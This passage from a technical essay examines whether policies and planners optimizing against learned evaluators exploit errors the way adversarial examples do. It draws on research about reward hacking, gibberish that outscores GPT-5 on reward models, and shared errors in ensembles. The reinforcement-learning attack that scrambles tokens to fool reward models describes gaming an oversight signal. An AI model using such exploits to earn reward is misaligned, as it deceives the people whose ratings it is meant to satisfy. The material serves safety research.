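Adam Gleave, who wrote the essay for FAR.AI, agreed with much of this. If people keep correcting the reward model, he thinks the worst likely outcome is a policy that bounces from one exploit to another, which would be useless but probably not very dangerous. He is less confident that the cost will stay manageable, because the number of corrections might grow exponentially. Suppose, for illustration, that exploits are combinations of 20 features. If the reward model learns a general lesson about each feature, 20 corrections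 might be enough. If it needs a separate correction for every combination, it needs about a million. Deliberate adversarial training has left models vulnerable, and Gleave sees no reason why the accidental kind should work better. (Experiments on repeated feedback bear on this directly.)

He also points out that the corrections depend on people recognizing exploits, so people may have no corrections to offer for work that is too complex for them to judge. This seems to be the weakest point in the commenter's argument, since AI supervisors are most useful for that kind of work. Gleave suggests that a supervisor might answer "I don't know" to suspicious inputs, which is probably easier than judging all of them correctly but still hard.

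The two also disagree about whether temporary exploits do lasting damage. Gleave worries that rewarding bad behaviour even for a while could build up a part of the policy that works against its designers, and that later corrections might only make that part harder to detect. The commenter expects such effects to be mostly harmless. As a precaution, Gleave suggests training a policy against the current reward model, collecting ratings of its outputs, and then returning the policy to its earlier state before training it again with the corrected reward model. The final policy would then never have earned reward for an exploit that people caught. This would require more ratings, and he proposes using the number of extra ratings to measure how serious the problem is.

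Researchers already measure reward models in a way that fits the commenter's argument. According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), the only known reliable way to quantify a reward model's robustness is to measure how long training runs before reward hacking appears. This shows how much optimization the model can withstand, whereas an attack would show only that some exploit exists. The drawback is that developers have to train until reward hacking appears to find that limit.

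### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about what to call an adversarial example. The rest concerns matters of fact:

1. How quickly a search for high scores leaves the region where the evaluator had training data. Supporters of the comparison expect this to happen early, while sceptics think a system with plenty of good options can often stay inside.
2. Whether an evaluator's errors are random flaws, or come from patterns that do predict true value until something optimizes them.
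3. What happens to true value as optimization gets stronger. It might keep rising, level off, or fall below where it started.
4. Whether ordinary optimization finds the same errors as a deliberate attack on the same evaluator, and how much longer it takes.
5. Whether looking further ahead corrects the mistakes of a value network or leads the search towards them.
6. How many overrated inputs a planner could bring about, given that it has to act in the physical world and can't set pixels one by one.
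7. Whether the most harmful failures come from false observations, or from bad outcomes that the evaluator scores highly even when the observations are accurate.
8. Whether new feedback removes exploits faster than the optimizer finds them, including exploits that people have trouble recognizing.

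## Whether optimizers leave the region the evaluator was trained on

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and almost every such list looks like television static. Pictures of real things occupy a thin region of that space, called the data manifold. An evaluator learns from examples in a similar region, and training does not correct its scores outside that region. Supporters of the analogy expect a search for high scores to leave the region quickly.

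### A line in a plane

Suppose an input consists of only two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and every training example lies on the line $x_2 = 0$. The correct label is positive when $x_1$ is above zero and negative when it is below. A linear classifier computes

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

and answers with the sign of the result. Training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The second input is always 0, so $w_2$ keeps the random value it had at the start.

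Suppose training ends with $w_1 = 1$, and $w_2$ happens to be $-20$. The classifier is right about every point on the line. It gives $(1, 0)$ a score of 1, but moving 0.06 off the line to $(1, 0.06)$ changes the score to $-0.2$ and flips the answer. No test on the line can detect the problem, because $w_2$ has no effect there.

When the data leave many directions unused, small weights can add up to a large effect, as they did for the panda, so no weight has to start at an unrealistic value like $-20$. Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 inputs of about size 1, and the data never vary in half of the directions. If each weight starts at about 0.01, an attacker can bring a score of 5 down to zero by moving about 0.1 in each unused direction. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, call the number of unused directions the codimension. They consider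 adversarial examples a natural result of learning a boundary that is correct on the data manifold but wrong just off it.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of this for neural networks with one hidden layer. Training never changes the parts of the weights that point away from the data, and a small step in a single direction can flip the network's answers for many inputs. Starting from smaller weights or penalizing large ones makes the network more robust. The proof requires the data to lie exactly in a flat subspace, with many more unused directions than hidden units. Real images fit this only approximately, though about 90% of the variation in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, lies in 98 of the 3,072 directions.

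*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) proposes a similar picture for real images. Training first brings the decision boundary (the surface where the classifier's answer changes) very close to the whole image manifold. It then makes shallow dents in the boundary so that each example ends up on the correct side.

### Errors off the manifold and errors on it

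Nobody knows exactly where the manifold of real photographs lies, so it is hard to check whether adversarial examples leave it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, avoided this problem by making a dataset whose manifold they knew. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. Every image on the manifold comes from some choice of letter, font and transformation.

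They attacked their classifiers with projected gradient descent, letting each pixel move by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each successful attack, they searched for the closest image on the manifold, which was almost always the original image. The attack had therefore left the manifold at nearly a right angle, as in the line example. They got the same result with handwritten characters, although they had to approximate that manifold from neighbouring images.

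A second attack changed only the transformation, so the result was always a genuine letter. Such on-manifold adversarial examples also exist, but they were significantly harder to find. On datasets of handwriting and clothing, where a learned image generator approximated the manifold, they often looked like meaningful edits, such as an 8 without its tail or a pullover without its collar.

Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more images, the classifiers made fewer mistakes on ordinary test images and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of the usual attacks barely changed. More data of the same kind therefore reduces on-manifold errors, which are ordinary mistakes, but will not fill the gaps in the training data that cause off-manifold errors.

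This may not apply to planners. Stutz and colleagues point out that staying on the manifold usually takes a larger change in the pixels, which helps explain why an attack with a cap on pixel changes leaves it. A planner has no such cap, so it might find its best-scoring option far away but still on the manifold.

Ordinary mistakes can also be easy to find even when they are extremely rare. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018, originally titled *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The two surfaces are the data manifold. One network saw 50 million training points and made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that could move only along the surface of the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from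 a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

This is partly a fact about spheres. If a classifier is wrong on a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error can be at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The bound holds for any classifier, however it works. In 500 dimensions an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million gives about 0.23. Making the classifier 100,000 times more accurate only slightly more than doubles the distance to its nearest mistake.

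A simpler network in the same paper shows how a model can have so much error and still test so well. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, described by 500 numbers, and the network is perfect only if all 500 fall within a certain range. After training on a million points, most of the numbers were outside that range. The network still made no errors on 20 million test points, because the wrong numbers average out for a typical point, but an attacker looks for the unusual points where they don't.

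Photographs don't lie on spheres, so we may learn little about them from the bound. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about five times closer than its accuracy required. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere result alone probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice.

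### How much of the space gets a high score

Recent measurements suggest that adversarial examples lie close to ordinary images in many directions, rather than in rare pockets of image space as early work described. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) started from 100 test images and looked for the nearest decision boundary, then the nearest in a perpendicular direction, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary mostly stayed close between those directions too. For a normally trained network, even the changes needed to reach the boundary in the 50th direction were hard to see.

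A nearby boundary means that a small change can alter the answer, but a planner specifically needs a high score. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied something closer to this in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. For each category, they looked at all the images that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this region by starting from random static and following the gradient of the network's confidence until it passed 90%. Apart from the stopping rule, a planner would do the same if its goal were to produce a cat, the network scored its attempts, and it could set every pixel freely. No planner has that much control in the physical world.

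They then measured how many dimensions the samples fill. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th of their principal directions, their main measure is

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

which equals $k$ when the samples vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others. For real CIFAR-10 images of one category, $d$ is about 10. For the images that a standard network confidently assigns to the category, it is about 3,060 out of 3,072. Nearly all of those images look like static.

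The figure of 3,060 may partly reflect how close the region is to random static, as well as how large it is. Static varies in every direction, and if the climb passes 90% confidence almost at once, the samples will too. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, still gives at least 500 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real images.

The same thing happened with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple caption such as "an image of a cat". Repeatedly adjusting static to raise its score produced images that scored 0.6 but still looked like static. The method worked just as well when the caption was a string of random letters.

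Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had smaller regions. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had about 250 dimensions, but a few categories had fewer, and for those, searches that started from static began to produce recognizable horses, dogs and deer. An evaluator that robust might steer even a search that can set every input number toward sensible inputs. For the standard networks, Salvatore and colleagues show fairly clearly that such a search leaves the manifold or never enters it.

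### Gibberish that beats GPT-5

Language models are a harder case, because a reward model normally scores text from a policy that has already learned to write. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the text doesn't have to come from such a policy. Its main target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

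The attack scrambles the policy's text before the reward model sees it. A language model writes by choosing numbers, each of which stands for a token in its vocabulary. In one version, a policy built on Qwen3-8B chose the numbers, and a program converted them to text using the vocabulary of a different model, Llama. In the other, the policy and the reward model shared a vocabulary, but a fixed random shuffle replaced each token with another. In both versions, a fluent answer from the policy reached the reward model as nonsense.

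The researchers then used reinforcement learning, relying only on the reward model's scores for the scrambled versions. They trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested on 100 others, with eight responses to each. They compared the results with GPT-5's answers and with strings of 2,048 random tokens. They repeated the attack on a second reward model, built on Qwen.

| Text scored | Llama-based reward model: mean score | Responses that beat GPT-5 | Qwen-based reward model: mean score | Responses that beat GPT-5 |
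|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Attack with another model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attack with a shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning response, which repeated strings such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among scraps of several languages, scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. If the reward model's scores are log odds, as in Stiennon and colleagues' model, the average gap between the shuffled attack and GPT-5 corresponds to odds of more than 100 billion to one in favour of the gibberish.

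Random tokens score low, so the reward model does not give nonsense high scores in general. Before training, the shuffled responses averaged $-18.15$, even lower than random tokens, and only about 1% of them beat GPT-5. The search had to find particular patterns, and it did so from scores alone at an ordinary learning rate.

Some of these patterns are oddly specific. The Qwen policy's responses, when cut short, had a lower average score than GPT-5's at every length tested up to 1,792 tokens. The Qwen policy's average was about 7 at 1,792 tokens and above 30 at the full 2,048.

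This is very strong evidence that a reward model can score outputs far too high off the manifold, and that a search with black-box access can find those errors. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the researchers removed both things that normally keep a policy's outputs close to natural language.

They turned off the KL penalty, which normally penalizes gibberish heavily. Suppose the starting policy gives each token of some 2,048-token gibberish a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that always wrote that text would have a KL divergence of about 14,000 nats from the starting policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty would be about 1,400 points, against a gain in reward of about 26. Repetitive text is easier to predict, so the actual penalty would be lower, but it would have to fall below about 26 points for the gibberish to be worthwhile.

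The scrambling removed the other restraint, which is that a language model already writes natural language. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy produces, and an ordinary policy almost never produces thousands of tokens of multilingual gibberish. Here, the program turned everything the policy wrote into gibberish from the first step. A KL penalty wouldn't have fixed this, because it would only have kept the policy close to its original fluent writing, which the program would still have scrambled.

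Zhang and colleagues describe their result as a fundamental vulnerability in using reward models as optimization targets. They are right in the sense that the evaluator's scores can't keep the policy on the manifold, but in ordinary training something else usually does.

### Failures that people can read

Most of the reward-model failures that researchers had reported before this were in readable text. Reward models give higher scores to answers that are too long, or that flatter the user, or that sound right without being right. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, add markdown formatting, emojis and certain stock phrases to the list. A long, flattering answer full of bullet points is unmistakably natural language. (Policies that ordinary training has pushed too far mostly stay readable as well.)

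In the terms used for images, these errors are on-manifold, which makes them ordinary mistakes. Zhang and colleagues note that a longer and more flattering answer may seem better even to a careful human reader, but the string "BrowserAnimationModule" would not.

But an optimizer can move away from the training data while staying on the manifold. Suppose one in a thousand answers in the reward model's training data runs to several pages. Such answers are natural text, but the reward model has learned little about how good they are. If it scores longer answers slightly higher, training will push the policy towards long answers until most of its output is of this rare kind. Maxwell considered this distribution shift the real issue, and Huang and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to it, because the scores become less reliable as the policy changes and the reward model stays fixed.

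The proposed remedy feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and keeps adjusting a small part of the reward model during training, without new human ratings. In a test comparing chat answers, it raised the policy's win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. This fits the diagnosis, though a better reward model might have helped for other reasons.

In language, whether an optimizer leaves the region depends on whether "the region" means typical answers or all natural text. A policy that starts from natural text and is penalized for moving away from it can easily drift to unusual answers, such as very long ones, but has little chance of reaching gibberish. A test set of typical answers could miss both problems, but a person reading the policy's output would notice gibberish immediately and might well approve of the long answers.

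### Designs, where nothing holds the search back

In design optimization, the search directly changes the numbers that describe a design. No pretrained model supplies sensible candidates, and the valid designs may form a thin manifold among all possible lists of numbers. If Salvatore and colleagues' result carries over, plain gradient ascent on a learned model should fail badly.

Optimizers sometimes leave the region the evaluator was trained on. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* compares plain ascent with a method that tries to prevent overestimates. Each method proposed 128 designs per trial, which were then scored with the true objective or a stand-in for it. The table shows average scores over eight trials for six of the seven tasks, where higher is better.

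| Task | Best design in the data | Plain ascent: best of 128 | Plain ascent: median design | Conservative model: median design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| Ant robot body | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.0 | 1.035 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Short DNA sequences that bind a protein | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
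| Longer DNA sequences that affect protein production | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.593 | 0.608 |

For the ant robot, even the best of 128 designs from plain ascent was much worse than a design already in the data. For the hopping robot, where a design consists of 5,126 network weights, plain ascent found mostly useless controllers and an occasional good one. That is good enough for a designer who can test all 128, but not for an agent that has to act on one plan.

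Yet for superconductors and the short DNA sequences, the median design from plain ascent beat everything in the data. The short sequences have eight letters, so there are only 65,536 of them and the search can't go very far. The superconductor result is harder to explain by the size of the search space, since those designs have 86 numbers and the ant's body has only 60. So a free search doesn't always fail, and the number of dimensions alone doesn't predict when it will.

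How long the search runs also matters. Plain ascent could reach good designs if it stopped after the right number of steps, but the designs' true performance soon fell as it continued. In practice the designer can't see the true performance, so doesn't know when to stop.

The conservative method deals with this by changing what the model learns. Let $D$ be the original data and $\mu$ the designs reached by climbing the current model $\hat f$ for 50 steps from designs in $D$, as the final search will do. Training minimizes

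$$\alpha \left( \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}[\hat f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\hat f(x)] \right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[(\hat f(x) - y)^2\right]$$

The last term is the usual loss for fitting the model to the measured values $y$. The first term lowers the predictions for designs that the search would reach and raises them for designs in the data. If $\alpha$ is large enough and some smoothness assumptions hold, the model's predictions for the designs that the search reaches will on average be no higher than the true values.

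The conservative method closely resembles adversarial training, but the paper calls the similarity between overrated designs and adversarial examples superficial. A common defence for classifiers is to make the model smoother, on the assumption that nearly identical images have the same label. Two nearly identical designs can perform very differently, so smoothing the model may not help and could hide a real difference. The conservative method instead lowers the model's estimates for designs a search would reach, without assuming that similar designs perform similarly.

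The penalty helps a great deal with robot bodies, where plain ascent does badly, but it lowers the median design's score for superconductors and short DNA sequences. It applies to good new designs as well as overrated ones. If $\alpha$ is too large, the search stays within the data.

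## Whether evaluator errors are random flaws or fragile but real signals

When a search finds an option that an evaluator overrates, the error may be an accident of training. The random weight of −20 in the line example was such an accident, and a second classifier trained on the same points would have a different weight. But an error can also come from a feature that predicts quality in ordinary cases, such as the length of a written answer, and stops predicting it once an optimizer inflates that feature. Averaging several evaluators can cancel accidental errors, but not a mistake that all of them learned from the same data.

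Adversarial examples made for one image classifier often fool others too, and the others may even give the same wrong label. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, presents this as a problem for the intuition that such errors are accidental. According to that intuition, gradient descent stops at the first solution it happens to find, which probably has "idiosyncratic quirks" on unfamiliar inputs. Unrelated quirks would be unlikely to produce the same errors in different models.

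### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the models coincide because they have learned the same thing from the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

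$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

which means that it correlates with the label. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes. A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$, so an attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

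Suppose a feature averages $+0.3$ on cats and $-0.3$ on dogs. If an attacker can shift it by up to 0.1 either way, the worst-case averages are $+0.2$ on cats and $-0.2$ on dogs, so the feature is robust. If the attacker can shift it by up to 0.5, the worst-case averages are $-0.2$ on cats and $+0.2$ on dogs, so the feature indicates the wrong animal. Robustness therefore depends on what the attacker is allowed to do as well as on the feature.

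Ordinary training for accuracy does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features. A classifier will learn to use a faint texture as readily as a pair of ears if both predict the label equally well.

### Learning from wrong labels

To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier almost entirely on those features. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a new class for it, altered the image very slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and then labeled it with the new class. To a person, the resulting training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.

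They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. The classifier was right 63.3% of the time when they had chosen the new classes at random, and 43.7% of the time when they had moved every class to the next one on the list. Training on the original images gives 95.3%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, the same two methods gave 87.9% and 64.4%.

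The fixed rule is the more convincing test. It labels every dog "frog" and every deer "dog", so a classifier that learned the visible shapes would call real dogs frogs. To recognize a real dog, the classifier has to rely on what it learned from the tiny changes that the attack made to pictures of deer.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that classifiers trained on the random version could be learning partly from robust features. The attack may leave faint traces of these features in the images, and the random labels don't contradict them. A linear classifier limited to ten robust features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the randomly labelled set, but only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-rule set. So robust features explain part of the 63.3%, but Goh found no sign that they explain the 43.7%.

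### Data without the non-robust features

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They started with an adversarially trained classifier, which therefore relied mostly on robust features. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations in the classifier's last hidden layer, then gave it the training image's label. The adjusted image now shared the features the classifier used, but its other features came from the unrelated image and no longer predicted the label.

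They then trained a new classifier on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard classifier in place of the robust one. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, where $\varepsilon$ caps the overall (Euclidean) size of the change to an image.

| Training | No attack | Attack with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | Attack with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
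| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with the robust classifier | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with the standard classifier | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so at least some of the vulnerability comes from the data. The improvement may be less general than it looks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues built a similar dataset, but accuracy was only 3.5% under a stronger attack that capped the change to each pixel.

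### Attacks that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also find errors that contain nothing of value. He trained ten extra classifiers $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ for the same task as the target $f$, then looked for a small change $\delta$ that minimizes

$$L(f, x + \delta, t) + \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x + \delta, y)$$

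where $L$ is the loss, $t$ is the wrong class the attacker wants and $y$ is the correct one. The change has to fool the target while the other ten stay right. If "plane" pictures usually have blue backgrounds, an ordinary attack that turns a dog into a plane may add some blue, which would push every classifier towards "plane". This attack avoids such changes.

Nakkiran's attack worked on the target 98.6% of the time, but the results fooled a freshly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the usual attack. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these adversarial examples. The new classifier learned the wrong labels and classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% when the experiment used the usual attack.

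He also constructed a case where the data have no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, apart from slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on nearly every test image after a change of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. People's preference labels are noisy too, so a reward model trained long enough to fit them all might become fragile in the same way.

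In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted all this. They had meant only that removing the accidents would leave the useful, non-robust features in place. They also thought that Nakkiran's results strengthened the case for a link between usefulness and transfer, since his attacks did not transfer and a new classifier learned nothing from them. In their own tests of five network architectures, those that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by the original attacks.

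Whether an attack finds random flaws or real features depends partly on how it searches. Nakkiran had to design his attack to avoid features that other classifiers share. A planner or training algorithm has no such constraint, so there is some reason to expect it to exploit shared features when they raise the score.

### Useful for one kind of learning

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes from these experiments that non-robust features are useful for predicting the labels of natural images, however strange they look to people. Li and colleagues doubt that this makes them real features, because a meaningless mark stamped on every training picture of a cat would also predict "cat" perfectly. They argue that a real feature should be useful for more than one kind of learning.

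They tested this with three methods that learn from images without labels: contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognize two altered copies of the same picture, filling in missing patches, and removing noise. They trained each network on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, then measured how well a simple classifier could use what the network had learned, as a fraction of the result with natural images. They also included ordinary training with labels, and scored each kind of feature by its worst result across the four methods.

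On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, non-robust features scored 0.645 for ordinary training but 0.074 for contrastive learning. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same.

This narrows Ilyas and colleagues' claim, but it doesn't remove the worry about evaluators. A reward model learns from labelled comparisons, and it can do well on them by using shortcuts that would be useless for any other purpose. The result suggests that an evaluator trained by a very different method might not share those shortcuts, although Li and colleagues tested only image models.

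### More features than dimensions

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) looks for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store features. A layer with 20 units can hold only 20 directions at right angles to one another, so it can keep at most 20 features completely separate. A network can store more features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This usually does little harm because most features are absent from any given input.

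An attacker can make the small overlaps add up. Suppose one feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, and the network filters out any reading below 0.5. An input containing two of the others at strength 1 raises the first feature's reading by $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$, which is below the threshold. An attacker who adds all 50 at strength 0.2 raises it by $50 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 1$, and the network detects a feature that isn't there. Both combinations have the same overall size, about 1.4, measured as the square root of the sum of squares.

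Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress up to 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to store more of them and, with one exception, made the networks more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced this superposition. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, because nobody knows how to change superposition directly in such a network. They also had to measure superposition indirectly, by how accurately a tool that separates activations into features could reconstruct the activations. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust versions, which fits their account but doesn't establish how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

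In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first released in October 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues made sharper predictions using an artificial task. Their network passed evidence for several classes through a narrow layer, then had to decide which class had the most. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and their changes to the input closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features. The account also partly held up in image classifiers with a narrow layer near the end, where the overlaps helped predict which other classes an attack would disturb.

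Superposition could also explain why attacks transfer. With uncorrelated inputs, each training run arranged the features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. Strong correlations in the data pushed every run towards the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. On this account, a feature is fragile only when a network stores it too close to features that affect the decision. Stevinson and colleagues argue that superposition is enough to produce adversarial examples, but don't claim it is necessary.

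Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this account to the one about non-robust features. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less overlap. To test this, Elimadi gave small networks 100 features, with 30 designated in advance as robust and 70 as non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of rarity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

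The experiment's design made this striking match likely. The networks were toy models that reconstruct their inputs, so no feature predicted a label, and "non-robust" meant only that a feature was weak. The robust features had a maximum strength of 6 and the non-robust ones 0.2. The attack could change an input by roughly 1 in total, which is enough to overwhelm any single non-robust feature. It is still an open question whether adversarial training does the same in a real classifier, where weak features may be valuable.

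### Long, confident and tidy answers

In preference data, longer answers tend to be better because they often cover more of the question. People who know a subject also tend to write about it confidently, and careful writers often format their work well. A reward model that gives some weight to length, confidence and formatting will predict people's choices more accurately than one that ignores them.

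A simple calculation shows how this goes wrong. Let $c$ be the useful content of an answer and $p$ its padding, measured from their averages, and suppose they are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The answer's length is $\ell = c + p$. Someone who sees only the length should predict

$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid \ell] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c) + \mathrm{Var}(p)}\,\ell = \frac{\ell}{2}$$

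Length correlates with content at 0.71, so rewarding length is a good rule for ordinary answers. But a policy that adds 4 units of padding gains 2 points without improving the answer. In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, length is a useful feature that stops being robust once the allowed changes include padding.

If raters prefer a confident tone even when it isn't justified, a reward model that favors that tone has learned their preferences correctly, and the mistake is treating those preferences as true value. The success of the gibberish that beat GPT-5 looks much more like an accident, because the strings it repeats are unlikely to predict quality in ordinary answers.

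Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, measured how badly such cues mislead eight reward models. They assembled 1,203 pairs of answers, one sound and one with a particular flaw. In the legal and policy questions, the two answers were almost equal in length. One kind of flaw was the omission of caveats that a careful lawyer would include. On those pairs, one reward model preferred the sound answer only 21% of the time and another 40%, while the other six did so 57% to 77% of the time. Larger models weren't reliably better. Across all the pairs, a model with 20 billion parameters did worse than one with 8 billion.

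### Errors that ensembles share

If reward models made unrelated errors, averaging enough of them would solve much of the problem. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested how much averaging helps. The team pretrained a language model five times from different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, again varying only the seed. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

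The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. The largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they made different picks more than half the time. Random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the models still agreed much more often than chance. Reinforcement learning against one reward model made the models' rankings diverge further.

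Some of each model's error was therefore its own, and ensembles did help. Combining five reward models worked better than using one, and it worked best when the five came from different pretraining runs. One way to see why is to split the score of reward model $j$ from pretraining run $i$ into parts:

$$U_{ij} = V + B + P_i + F_{ij}$$

Suppose a model's score is $V + B + P_i + F_{ij}$, where $V$ is the true value, $B$ is an error that all the models share, $P_i$ is an error from the pretraining run and $F_{ij}$ is an error from the final training. If the three errors are independent and each has variance 1, a single model has an error variance of 3. Averaging five models from the same pretraining run reduces this to 2.2, and averaging five from different runs reduces it to 1.4. Adding more models can't bring it below 1, because averaging doesn't reduce $B$.

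*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a similar result for training with a KL penalty. If the reward models' errors are unbiased, training against an ever larger ensemble of these models approaches the result of training against the true reward, but errors that the models share remain exploitable.

Eisenstein and colleagues saw these shared errors in the outputs. When they trained against ensembles that scored factual accuracy, the summaries became too short. When the ensembles scored overall quality, the summaries became too long. Chat assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock formats. The errors depended on the task, which makes sense if the ensembles had learned real correlations. A short summary has fewer statements that could be false, and a long one usually covers more of the original post.

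This is the best evidence here that some evaluator errors are fragile but real signals. It isn't proof, because the reward models in each ensemble also shared an architecture, a pretraining corpus and a set of labelled examples, any of which could have given them a common flaw.

### Transfer and more data

The explanations lead to different expectations about whether a second evaluator would catch an error and whether more training data would remove it.

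| Source of the error | Transfer to another evaluator | Effect of more data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting, as with the wrong labels on black and white images | Little, unless the models fit the same noise in the same way | May help, as may stopping earlier |
| Weights that training never corrected, as in the line example | Little, because the starting weights are random | None, if the new data leave the same directions unused |
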